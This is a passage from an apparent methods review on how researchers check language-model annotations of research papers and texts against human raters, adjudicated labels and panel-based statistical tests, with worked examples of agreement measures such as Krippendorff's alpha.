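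Only the authors' own answers are a sound standard for checking gender inferred from names. A human rater and a model may agree perfectly and still both mislabel a man whose name is usually a woman's. Errors are also likely to be uneven across groups. Chinese names written in Latin letters often lose the characters that hint at gender, so the error rate could be low overall but high for Chinese authors, who write a large share of machine-learning papers.

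Self-reports could even help check the skill ratings. Authors may overrate themselves, but they know who did the work, and a polished paper is less likely to mislead them. Suppose their self-ratings correlate with their true skill at 0.5. If the factor shared by the six raters is skill, Gemini 3's ratings should correlate with the self-ratings at about 0.91 × 0.5 = 0.46. A correlation near zero would suggest that the experts and the models had agreed about something other than skill.

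## Comparison with adjudicated labels: surveys of thousands of papers

Most questions in surveys of the research literature, unlike ratings of skill or quality, have an answer in the paper, so researchers can test a model against adjudicated labels. To produce these labels, two people label a sample of papers independently and discuss their disagreements, and a third person decides any that remain. The researchers then score the model against the adjudicated labels and, if the score is good enough, use it to label thousands of papers that nobody on the team has read.

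The score is a good guide to those thousands of labels only if the adjudicated labels are accurate and the sample resembles the rest of the papers. In practice, neither condition fully holds.

### Six models and 72 annotation tasks

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used this design for their survey of data labelling in NLP. They recorded each annotation task separately, meaning each case where people follow one set of instructions on one set of data. The 41 hand-labelled papers contained 72 such tasks. Six models labelled the same papers, with these results against the adjudicated labels:

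| Rater | Percent agreement | Average alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.4% | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.9% | 0.47 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.8% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.4% | 0.42 |
| Humans with each other | 79.2% | 0.59 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled the 1,603 papers in the main dataset. The table is less informative about the other models because the models did not all receive the same text. The two Gemini models and GPT-4.1 received each paper in full, while the three open-weight models received only the sections that seemed likely to describe annotation, up to 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words). Some of the open-weight models' errors may therefore concern passages they were not given.

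Average alpha is 0.606 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.585 for the humans. One category, the annotators' country of origin, accounts for the whole difference. Few papers report it, and its alpha is 0.653 for the model and −0.052 between the humans. Without this category, the averages are 0.604 for the model and 0.612 for the humans.

The figures also leave out some of the model's failures. They cover 71 tasks for the humans but only 64 for the model. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the researchers had to match each task in the reference set with one in the model's output, and the model had probably produced no match for the other eight. If every answer on those eight tasks counted as wrong, the model's agreement would fall from 79.9% to 71%. The humans had an advantage because they settled how many tasks a paper contained before they labelled them.

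### Agreement by category

The averages cover 25 categories. The model had the higher alpha in 13 and the humans in 11, with a tie on political orientation. These are the most informative categories, ordered from the humans' largest lead to the model's:

| Category | Humans with each other, percent | Humans with each other, alpha | Model with adjudicated labels, percent | Model with adjudicated labels, alpha |
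|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper topic | 77.5 | 0.677 | 70.3 | 0.290 |
| Value of the agreement measure | 93.0 | 0.897 | 75.0 | 0.603 |
| How annotators were recruited | 66.2 | 0.518 | 59.4 | 0.384 |
| Payment rate | 95.8 | 0.909 | 90.6 | 0.784 |
| Annotators' age | 98.6 | 0.949 | 96.9 | 0.858 |
| Type of task | 73.2 | 0.660 | 71.9 | 0.638 |
| Total number of annotators | 73.2 | 0.693 | 71.9 | 0.681 |
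| Annotators' expertise | 52.1 | 0.353 | 53.1 | 0.399 |
| Number of items labelled | 49.3 | 0.453 | 57.8 | 0.546 |
| Guidelines available | 66.2 | 0.328 | 71.9 | 0.433 |
| Country of residence | 84.5 | 0.336 | 89.1 | 0.529 |
| Filtering after annotation | 66.2 | 0.194 | 85.9 | 0.602 |
| Country of origin | 88.7 | −0.052 | 96.9 | 0.653 |

Because there are so few tasks, many of these alphas have a margin of error of about ±0.2, so most of the gaps mean little on their own. The extreme cases are more informative because they have different causes.

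On expertise, the humans and the model each matched the adjudicated label only about half the time. The codebook offers five values, including "not reported" and "general language task". Suppose students rate how fluent some text is, and the paper doesn't mention their background. The right value depends on whether the reader thinks judging fluency takes expertise. The team can agree on a value through discussion, but the paper doesn't contain the answer. A rule listing which tasks need expertise would probably help, but a more capable model wouldn't help much.

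The model's poor result on paper topic may reflect its instructions more than its ability to identify topics. The human raters had definitions of ten topics and were told to choose one, or at most two. The model got only the topic names and could list any number. The researchers counted any overlap between two lists as agreement. The model's percent agreement was only seven points below the humans', but its alpha was less than half of theirs. If both figures follow the usual formula, the agreement expected by chance was about 30% for the humans and 58% for the model. That would happen if the model listed several topics per paper, because longer lists are more likely to overlap by chance. A fair test would give the model the same definitions and limit as the human raters.

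The model did far better than the human baseline on filtering, which means removing unreliable labels or raters after data collection. A paper may mention in half a sentence that its authors discarded workers who failed an attention check, and a rater who misses this is corrected in discussion with one who noticed it. The model may have read more thoroughly, but it also had better instructions, because its prompt named attention checks and repeated questions as signs of filtering and the human codebook didn't.

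### Why the comparison is uneven

The human baseline measures agreement between two people who both make mistakes, while the model is scored against labels after discussion has removed many of those mistakes. As explained earlier, two humans who are each right on 90% of yes-or-no labels, with independent errors, agree on 82%. If adjudicated labels are 98% correct, a model that is right on only 85% of papers agrees with them on 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.02 = 83.6%, so it beats the human baseline although it is less accurate than either human. A third, equally accurate human would score 88.4% against the same labels.

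Under the square-root rule, if the adjudicated labels were perfect and errors were independent, a typical human would have had an average alpha of about 0.77 with them across the 24 categories where the human baseline is positive. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.60 in those categories. It exceeded the alpha expected from a single human only on filtering (0.60 against 0.44). Real adjudicated labels contain errors, so a fair standard lies between 0.585 and 0.77.

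Kunilovskaya and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a symmetric check, comparing the model with the individual human labels from before the discussion. Over 126 matched tasks, agreement was 74.8% and the average alpha was 0.602. The model's percent agreement was 4.4 points below the human baseline, but its alpha was slightly above it. The model's agreement was also five points lower with individual labels than with adjudicated ones, while its alpha was almost unchanged. The paper does not break this check down by category, so a few rare labels may be raising the average alpha, as country of origin did in the main comparison. The evidence supports the researchers' description of the model as comparable to a human rater, but not a claim that it is better.

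Adjudication can also put a model at a disadvantage. Nakamura and colleagues kept their raters from discussing difficult texts, because discussion creates shared interpretations that the codebook doesn't record and the model never receives. Kunilovskaya and colleagues held pilot rounds and long group discussions. If the group decided there that doctoral students count as experts, the adjudicated labels would follow that decision, and a model that hadn't been given the rule would lose points. Writing every decision into the codebook before running the model removes this disadvantage.

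A fairer baseline would score a new human against the same adjudicated labels as the model. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in a survey of how NLP papers report human evaluation of long generated texts. Two lead authors agreed on labels for five papers, and three other contributors labelled the same papers independently. On yes-or-no questions, the contributors matched the agreed labels 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The contributors had not helped to produce the agreed labels, so a model's score against those labels would be directly comparable. However, five papers is a very small sample, and the contributors had trained with the lead authors for three weeks.

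Mei and colleagues didn't use this figure as the standard for their model, GPT-4o mini. They reported its labels for every question where its accuracy against the hand-labelled papers exceeded 0.75. If nearly all or nearly none of the papers meet a criterion, a model could pass this threshold by always giving the same answer.

### Four questions about text-generation papers

*Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026) covers 14,171 papers from four NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, read each paper and answered four yes-or-no questions: whether it addresses text generation, and whether it evaluates the output with automatic metrics, with a language model as judge, and with human raters. A majority vote decided each answer. A fourth model then checked the answers for the accepted papers against the full text to produce the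 combined labels.

Eleven NLP researchers labelled 110 papers by hand. Two of them labelled each paper, and a third person settled each disagreement. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the final label always matches one of them. On average, a researcher therefore agrees with the final labels on all the papers where the two agreed and on half of the rest.

| Question | Humans with each other | Average human with final labels | Combined model labels with final labels |
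|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 81.8% | 90.9% | 77.3% |
| Automatic metrics | 80.0% | 90.0% | 74.5% |
| Language model as judge | 89.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Human evaluation | 91.8% | 95.9% | 90.0% |

The middle column favours the humans, because their answers helped decide the final labels, and the first column favours the models, so a fair baseline lies between the two. The models scored below both figures on text generation and automatic metrics, and slightly below both on human evaluation. They scored above both only on the use of language models as judges, where they beat the middle column by one paper.

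The researchers conclude that combining the models brought an advantage, since the combined labels had the highest overall agreement. However, the combined labels matched 371 of the 440 final answers, only one more than DeepSeek-R1 alone.

Most disagreements about text generation involved papers that were actually about classification, or whose systems produce something other than ordinary language, such as code. The researchers later removed 15 such tasks and analysed 3,334 papers on the most common remaining tasks. The agreement figures describe the labels before this removal, so the final dataset is probably cleaner than they suggest.

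### Papers missing from the sample

All 110 papers came from those that the majority vote had accepted as text-generation papers. This selection inflates recall on that question, which is the share of real text-generation papers that the models accept. The sample can't contain papers that the vote wrongly rejected, so the vote's recall in the sample is 100% whatever its true recall. The selection also inflates each model's recall, because a paper could enter the sample only if at least two of the three models had accepted it. The study's reported recall of 0.96 to 1.00 would have been high even if the models had missed many papers.

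To estimate how many papers the models had missed, the researchers sampled 120 rejected papers. Two people read each one. They both agreed with the rejection of 117 papers and disagreed with each other about the other three. If all three were real text-generation papers, the models wrongly rejected 2.5% of about 5,500 papers, or roughly 140. The hand-labelled sample suggests that the models correctly accepted about 6,460 of the 8,665 papers they accepted, so recall would be 6,460 / (6,460 + 140), or about 98%. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval, where 7% of the rejections were wrong, recall would be 94%. The high recall figure was therefore right, but the only evidence for it is the sample of 120 rejected papers.

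The same selection makes other measures look worse than they should. The majority vote was yes for all 110 papers in the sample, and the final human label was yes for 82 of them. Agreement was therefore 74.5%, but kappa was zero because the vote never varied. Weighting the two samples by the numbers of papers accepted and rejected gives an estimate for the same model answers across the whole collection, with agreement of about 84% and a kappa of about 0.7.

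Mei and colleagues used three models to select 3,620 papers on long-form text generation from a set of 9,172, and then to select 1,891 of these that used human evaluation. They also checked 50 papers that passed the first filter but failed the second, and found that three did contain human evaluation. They call this a false negative rate of about 6%, but that term means the share of relevant papers that the models missed, and their 6% is the share of rejections that were wrong.

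The models accepted 1,891 papers and rejected 1,729. About 6% of the rejections were wrong, so the models missed about 100 relevant papers, or 5% of the relevant ones if every accepted paper was relevant. The two percentages are close because the models accepted and rejected similar numbers of papers. If they had rejected ten times as many with the same share of errors, they would have missed over 1,000, or 35% of the relevant ones. The check also doesn't cover the 4,788 papers that the models had excluded earlier because they didn't seem to involve long-form generation.

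Researchers may drop difficult papers from the sample before any model reads them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues began with 61 papers for hand labelling and dropped 20. In some, the raters couldn't agree on how many annotation tasks the paper contained, even after a third person had read it. In others, at least two raters found more than three tasks that were hard to label. The researchers couldn't exclude such papers from the 1,603 that the model labelled, because nobody read those first. The model's agreement is therefore probably higher on the remaining 41 papers than it would be on the main dataset.

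The mix of topics also differed. Open-ended text generation was a topic of 10% of the hand-labelled papers but 44% of the main dataset, while linguistics was a topic of 24% of the hand-labelled papers but only 4% of the main dataset. The examples in the model's prompt also resemble several of the hand-labelled papers, including studies of misogyny, online attacks and headline writing. If the researchers wrote the prompt with those papers in mind, it would have helped the model on the test in a way it wouldn't on new papers.

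### Values lost with the tables

Some errors occur before the model starts reading. Another part of *Order in the Evaluation Court* used a model to look for papers that compare language models with human raters as judges of generated text, and then to record every reported score, such as the correlation between the two for fluency. Nine researchers did the same for 90 papers, with two people reading each one.

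The two humans agreed on whether a paper contained such a comparison 75.6% of the time. The researchers then merged their findings, counting a comparison if either person had found one. The model agreed with the merged labels on 88.9% of papers, about as often as the average human, who agreed with them on 87.8%. The human figure is higher than 75.6% because one of the two people always matched the merged label when they disagreed.

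The model did much worse at collecting the scores themselves. It found an average of 4.31 data points per paper with such comparisons, while the humans found 13.86. The human figure combines two people's findings, so one person would have found fewer, but the gap is too large for this to be the main reason. The values the model did record were accurate, with 91% within 0.05 of a value found by a human.

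The researchers trace the missing values to the software that converted the papers from PDF to text. It lost much of the content of tables, where papers usually report separate scores for fluency, coherence and other criteria. Scores for overall quality survived more often because papers repeat them in the text. These scores made up 26.3% of the model's data points but only 5.9% of the humans'. Language models also tend to agree better with humans on overall quality than on fluency or coherence. The model's data would therefore have exaggerated how well language models replace human judges, so the study used the human data from 70 papers for that analysis.

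A better language model can't recover numbers that are missing from its input. The remedy is to use a conversion that preserves tables, or a model that reads images of the pages. The same problem may have affected Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who also converted papers to plain text. Apart from topic, their model's largest deficit was on the values of agreement measures, with an alpha of 0.603 against 0.897 between humans. They remind the model several times in the prompt to look for these values in tables, but that helps only if the tables are still readable. Comparing the model's errors on values from tables with those on values from running text would show whether conversion caused the deficit.

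### Posts on which three models had already agreed

Adjudication gives every item a label, including those on which raters disagreed. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, instead kept only items on which three models agreed. The benchmark, ContentBench, consists of 1,000 invented social media posts about research papers. Each post is sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a neutral question or a statement about procedure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and then both models and Claude Opus 4.1 labelled them independently. Haman reviewed all 1,000 labels afterwards, but no human labelled the posts independently.

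Haman tested 59 models in September 2025, and the best low-cost ones matched 97–99% of the labels. These rates are far higher than most of those in the surveys of papers, but they measure something different. The ContentBench project page notes that the three jury models necessarily score 100%, because the benchmark contains only posts on which they agreed. Related models may have a smaller advantage of the same kind. The four highest scores belong to smaller Gemini models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote half of the posts and voted on all of them. The smaller models may be good at the task, but they may also tend to label posts the way the larger model does.

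The unanimity rule explains only a small part of the high scores. In the half of the benchmark that is balanced across the five categories, it removed 18 of 518 candidates. If a model that scored 99% on the remaining 500 had got all 18 wrong, its score would still have been 95.6%. Most of the selection happened when the models wrote the posts. Each post had to make a single point and be easy for a human to interpret. In the balanced half, it also had to receive the label its writer had intended. Real posts can mix praise with criticism or fit none of the categories, but such posts were unlikely to become candidates.

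The other half of the benchmark is harder because it contains 500 sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had mislabelled. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, matched 76% of the labels in the balanced half but only 4% in this one. The benchmark can therefore distinguish strong models from weak ones, but it can't measure how often a strong model would agree with humans on real posts.

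Nakamura and colleagues provide evidence that the figure would be lower. In their study, models tended to disagree with one another on the same texts that divided humans, and agreement was lower in a sample weighted towards contested texts. If 70% of real posts were as clear as those in ContentBench, and a model matched a human's label on 98% of those but only half of the contested remainder, its overall agreement would be about 84%. Haman likewise limits the result to clearly classifiable posts and doesn't present it as proof that the models equal trained human raters.

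## Treating the model as one more rater on a panel

Scoring a model against adjudicated labels puts it at a disadvantage to the human raters, who helped produce those labels. A panel design avoids this by having several people label the same items independently. Without having to decide which labels are correct, researchers then check whether the panel agrees just as well when the model replaces one person. If it does, the model is as good a panel member as a person by that measure, although it may share the others' mistakes.

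### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
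2. Find F, the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as that person, and H, the share on which that person scores at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test the null hypothesis that F ≤ H − ε, where ε is a margin in the model's favour. If the data reject it, the model beats that person.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

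The margin reflects the lower cost of a model's labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online).

Suppose experts A, B and C and a model label whether each of 100 papers is mainly theoretical, and the researchers leave out C. When A and B disagree, C and the model each match exactly one of them, so they tie. They also tie when they give the same label. Only the papers on which A and B agree but C and the model differ can separate them. Say there are 20 such papers, and A and B side with C on 12 and with the model on 8. Then F is 0.88 and H is 0.92. The test statistic is

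t = (H − F − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of papers and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single papers, here 0.448.

| Margin | Suggested for | t | p | Does the model beat C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Experts | −3.57 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| 0.15 | Trained workers | −2.46 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 0.10 | Crowd workers | −1.34 | 0.09 | No |

C did slightly better than the model, but the model still counts as beating C once the margin for experts is applied. A pass therefore means that the model is not much worse than a person, given how much cheaper it is. At a margin of 0.2, a model that did worse than each expert on 15 papers and better on only 5 would still pass.

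Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. None of the datasets consisted of research papers. Nearly every model they examined failed when the margin was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3, so researchers who use the test should choose the margin before they see the results.

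### Rare labels and weak panels

The test is based on percent agreement, so it has the usual problem that a model can do well without ever finding a rare label. Suppose three experts correctly find a rare feature in the same 5 of 100 papers, and a model labels all 100 as lacking it. The model ties with each expert on 95 papers and loses on 5. Even at the strictest suggested margin, 0.1, t is −2.28 and p is 0.012 for each expert, which is still significant after the correction, so the model passes.

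Similarly, in one dataset used by Calderon and colleagues, people rating summaries gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B was the only model that gave top scores about as often, and it passed the test for consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset had the lowest correlation with the human scores (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

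*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the test, compares the agreement of two panels directly. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and the mixed one. The model passes if the replacement reliably lowers alpha by no more than a small margin, which by default is a tenth of the distance between the human panel's alpha and 1. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.56. In the example with the rare feature, replacing one expert with the model that always says no would lower alpha from 1 to 0.48, and the model would fail.

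Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Success depended mainly on the task. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human raters' alpha was 0.90 and adding any model to the panel lowered it to 0.61 or less.

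One dataset included the correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing meant being accurate. People labelled its images correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

A pass means little when the human raters barely agree. In simulations, a model that gave random labels sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was above. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' survey of data labelling, at least two categories (country of origin and filtering after annotation) fell below 0.2. Surveys of papers also rarely have enough raters for either test. In most, two people read each paper and a third sees only the disagreements.

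### Three experts and four models on cancer-virus papers

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, from August 2026, describes a panel that assessed 24 papers on whether a virus related to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three experts from a group of seven read each paper and answered questions about its relevance, reliability, strength of evidence and support for ten criteria of causation. They didn't see the answers from the models, which were GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025.

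The researchers measured how well the three experts agreed, then added one model as a fourth rater and measured again. Across all questions, adding GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano made no significant difference, and the researchers call these models indistinguishable from experts. Adding either Gemini model significantly lowered agreement.

The Gemini models differed from the experts mainly in being more lenient about causation. One paper only compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 8 and 10 out of 10 on the causal criteria, although such a correlation is weak evidence of cause. On the multiple-choice questions, adding either Gemini model to the panel left agreement unchanged, while adding either GPT-5 model raised it. The causal score also strongly affects the overall result, because the researchers added up points from all the questions,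 and it could contribute up to 10 points per paper, compared with one for a multiple-choice question.

Adding a model to a panel of three experts makes the gap between the model and the experts look half as large. The experts form three pairs, and the model adds three more. If pairs of experts match on 70% of answers but the model matches each expert on only 50%, average agreement falls to 60%, so a 20-point gap appears as 10 points. This doesn't affect the researchers' significance test, because the test ranks the differences and halving all of them leaves the ranks unchanged.

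A bigger problem is that this test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, so a model counts as indistinguishable unless the data show that it differs. In the alternative annotator test, a model is presumed worse until the data show otherwise. A small sample therefore makes this test easier to pass, while it makes the alternative annotator test harder. Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes this test easier to pass. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on the rating scales were higher than the experts', but the difference didn't count as significant because the corrected p-value was 0.198. If the researchers corrected for all 15 pairs of the six groups they compared, the uncorrected value was about 0.013. To make a fairer claim about GPT-5, they would need to set a margin and show that any loss of agreement is smaller than that.

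Good agreement on set questions didn't guarantee a careful reading. A clinician in training found 13 contradictions in the papers, such as numbers that didn't match. When given the full papers, two of the models caught just one of these and the other two caught none. When three of the models received only the relevant passages, they caught between 9 and 12. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 also found eight contradictions that the trainee had missed. GPT-5 Nano, one of the two models that matched the experts overall, made seven factual errors in 75 written answers.

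### Agreement of 92% and an alpha of 0.34

At least two of the three experts chose the same answer on 310 of 336 multiple-choice questions (92%), but their alpha was only 0.34. The researchers relied mainly on the share of matching pairs rather than alpha, and they describe the experts' agreement as strong.

The 92% is much less impressive than it sounds. With two options, at least two of three people must agree. With k equally likely options, the probability that three people who answer at random all differ is (k − 1)(k − 2) / k². The chance that at least two agree is then:

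| Options | At least two of three agree by chance |
|---|---|
| Two | 100% |
| Three, equally likely | 78% |
| Four, equally likely | 63% |
| Three, chosen 70%, 20% and 10% of the time | 92% |

Three people who ignored the papers could therefore reach 92% if they all favoured the same option. The share of expert pairs who gave the same answer is more informative. The reported median and quartiles imply that all three experts agreed on between half and three quarters of the questions, so two experts agreed between 64% and 81% of the time, which is fair agreement but not a 92% consensus.

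The researchers objected to alpha because a single answer could change it a great deal. That is a good reason to distrust an alpha for one question across 24 papers, but a weaker reason to distrust an alpha for all 336 questions, which rests on 1,008 answers. They could have objected instead that alpha counts every mismatch equally. The experts gave directly opposed answers to only four of the questions, with one finding that a paper supported a criterion and another that the paper refuted it. In most other cases where all three differed, they had interpreted the evidence differently without contradicting one another. An alpha that penalises opposed answers more than neighbouring ones would probably have been higher.

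The researchers also dropped the ten questions that allowed several answers, because the experts disagreed systematically on them. Some chose "appropriate" methodology where others chose "inappropriate". Dropping them was reasonable without a usable standard, but the conclusion therefore covers only the kinds of question on which experts could agree.

### Texts that divide both people and models

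A model and a person may disagree because one of them made an error or because the text fits more than one label. Nakamura and colleagues' study of 14 political science tasks provides the best evidence on how often the text is the cause. Models agreed less with people in the seven tasks where people agreed less with one another.

Nakamura and colleagues then looked at single texts. They left out one of their three human raters at a time, sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed, and compared the models' labels with those of the person left out. In the tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched that person on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and on 66% where they didn't. In the other tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no label, the third decides the majority, so the 66% is also how often the models matched the human majority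 on those texts, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The models also disagreed with one another on these texts. In the tasks with higher human agreement, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 8% of the time when the human raters were unanimous and 25% when the raters were split. The pattern was almost the same in the other tasks. Disagreement between models is a useful sign that a text is hard, but it misses many cases, because two models still agreed three times out of four on texts that divided the human raters.

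A text can be hard to label without being ambiguous. It might have a right answer that takes background knowledge or close attention to find, and both people and models could miss it. If so, better raters would help more than better instructions.

These agreement figures don't come from research papers and shouldn't be carried over to them. Two raters can disagree about something a paper states clearly, because a rater may overlook the relevant sentence in a long text, or the model may never receive a table that was lost in conversion. The results are most relevant to labels that need interpretation, such as whether annotators count as experts. For those labels, researchers would do well to check whether people disagree on the same papers before they attribute disagreement to model error.

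### Clearer instructions

The strongest evidence that ambiguity matters comes from changing the instructions while keeping the texts the same. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, a clearer codebook for one task, judging whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, more than doubled human alpha. It also raised agreement between people and most of the recent models, several of which reached 0.54 to 0.64, compared with 0.64 among the people. Two small older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

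Part of the human improvement may have come from practice, since the three raters had already labelled the same texts once. They were also the paper's authors, so they presumably understood the new rules better than a stranger would. These advantages can't explain everything, because the models worked only from the written codebook and their labels still moved closer to the human raters' labels. However, this was only one task, and its first codebook was unusually vague.

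A study of peer reviews suggests that the same applies to judgements about research papers. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, had graduate students and eight models judge whether the criticisms and questions in reviews rested on a misreading of the paper. A criticism often combines several claims, some true and some false, and people differed in how much weight they gave to each. Ryu and colleagues therefore used a model to split each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and had people and models judge the premises separately. They then combined the results into a score for the whole argument. Weighted kappa between people and models, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose as follows:

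| Model | Whole argument judged at once | Premises judged separately, then combined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The models received the same papers both times, and only the question changed. A codebook for research papers could apply this lesson by replacing "Is the evaluation sound?" with separate questions about the baseline, the sample and the statistics.

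Clearer questions didn't bring these models up to the level of the students. Across all the criticisms and questions, the models' weighted kappa with the final human labels ranged from 0.26 to 0.38, while the median alpha among the students was 0.489. By the formula for averages, one more student should score about 0.60 against the combined labels of three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the students had rechecked their largest disagreements before Ryu and colleagues calculated alpha. The students could also consult the authors' replies to the reviewers, and the models didn't receive figures or appendices. Giving the authors' replies to Claude Sonnet 4 raised its kappa only from 0.38 to 0.42, so missing information of that kind explains little of the gap. Newer models may do better.

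### Low agreement with published labels

Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) also re-labelled texts from 14 political science studies, but reached a much less favourable conclusion. They used 15 models of 4 to 120 billion parameters to produce more than 300 million labels. Alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the original labels, and from 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. Both ranges fall below the recommended threshold of 0.8, and they advised using models only for labels with explicit evidence in the text.

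Much of the dispute is about what level of agreement to require. Across the 14 tasks Nakamura and colleagues chose, human alpha averaged 0.45 and reached 0.8 on only one. If the tasks Yang and colleagues used were similarly hard, an alpha of 0.41 would be close to the human baseline, but 0.12 would still be poor.

The studies also differed in the labels they compared the language models with. Nakamura and colleagues produced new human labels with the same codebook that the models received. Yang and colleagues used the published labels, some of which came from people and some from supervised models, which are programs trained on a set of human labels and then applied to the rest of the texts. Supervised models make mistakes too, and these can lower their agreement with a language model. Suppose people agree at 0.45, so that a person, or a language model of the same quality, correlates with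 the underlying concept at √0.45 = 0.67. If the supervised model correlates with the concept at only 0.50, a language model as good as a person would agree with its labels at about 0.67 × 0.50 = 0.34, which is within the range Yang and colleagues found.

The original human raters may also have followed unwritten rules, which would put any newcomer at a disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker. Nakamura and colleagues compared their own labels with those of the original raters on three of their tasks, and found no systematic sign that they disagreed with the original raters more than with one another. This makes errors by supervised models and the lack of a human baseline more likely explanations, although three tasks are too few to settle the question.

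Newer models probably explain little of the difference. Nakamura and colleagues found that open models from 2025, such as Gemma 3 27B, did about as well as GPT-5.5. The choice of texts and concepts may matter more. Yang and colleagues found high agreement where the evidence was explicit and low agreement where the label had to be inferred. A direct test would run the same models on the same texts and compare their labels with the published ones and with fresh labels from several people. It would also record which published labels came from a program.

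Reference labels can't explain all disagreement. *Benchmark Illusion* describes a reanalysis of Russian television news in which two models, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-120B, disagreed with each other on half of the fragments.

Whatever the right labels are, two models that differ this often can label at most 75% of fragments correctly, averaged across the two. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) concludes that the models interpreted the task in systematically different ways and did not just make random errors.

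### Who sits on the panel

How well a model does depends on the people it is compared with. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task. Like the models, the crowd workers disagreed more on the texts that divided the three doctoral students. But on both the easier and the harder tasks, they agreed with the students considerably less than the models did. A model could therefore beat a panel of crowd workers and still fall short of trained raters. The 20 texts were those the models had agreed on most and least, so the exact figures may not hold for ordinary texts.

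Models may also agree more with non-experts. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 20 language tasks and found that the models' labels correlated more strongly with non-experts' labels than with experts'. This may be partly due to the tasks, since researchers tend to hire experts for the harder ones.

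Calderon and colleagues recommend using expert raters wherever possible, and warn that someone could make a model look good by choosing weak raters. If only one expert is available, they suggest treating that expert's labels as the standard and testing whether the model or a group of non-experts comes closer to them. This could suit a survey in which one senior researcher and several students label the papers, but the model would score better by copying the senior researcher's habits.

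A model can agree well with a mixed panel overall but poorly with some of its members. Omar and colleagues examined a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations whose raters differed in age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed within every group. For research papers, the equivalent groups might be theorists and engineers.

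Familiarity with a paper's subject might also change the human baseline. Ryu and colleagues tried to account for this by dividing 15 graduate students into five groups by research interest and having each group of three choose eight conference submissions relevant to all its members. Even so, agreement differed between groups, with a median alpha of 0.489 and a maximum of 0.663. A model that agreed with people at an alpha of 0.55 would be above the baseline in one group and below it in another.

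The difference between groups doesn't show that familiarity raises agreement, because every group read papers close to its own interests. Some groups may have had clearer papers or more careful raters. Measuring the effect of familiarity would require each group to label some of another group's papers as well. Familiar readers might agree more because they understand the methods, or less because they notice problems that an outsider would miss.

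## Blind quality checks and effects on later analyses

Comparing a model with even a carefully chosen panel can only show whether the model labels as the panel's members do. Two other designs go beyond measuring agreement. In one, an expert chooses between human and model labels without knowing which are which. In the other, researchers check whether errors in the labels would change the conclusion of the study that uses them.

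### Experts who don't know the source

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three people and five models label 2,560 messages from educators to an AI assistant for schools. The codebook had 72 labels, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". A message could have any number of labels and had about two on average. The three people had discussed borderline cases over three practice rounds and wrote the label definitions that the models received.

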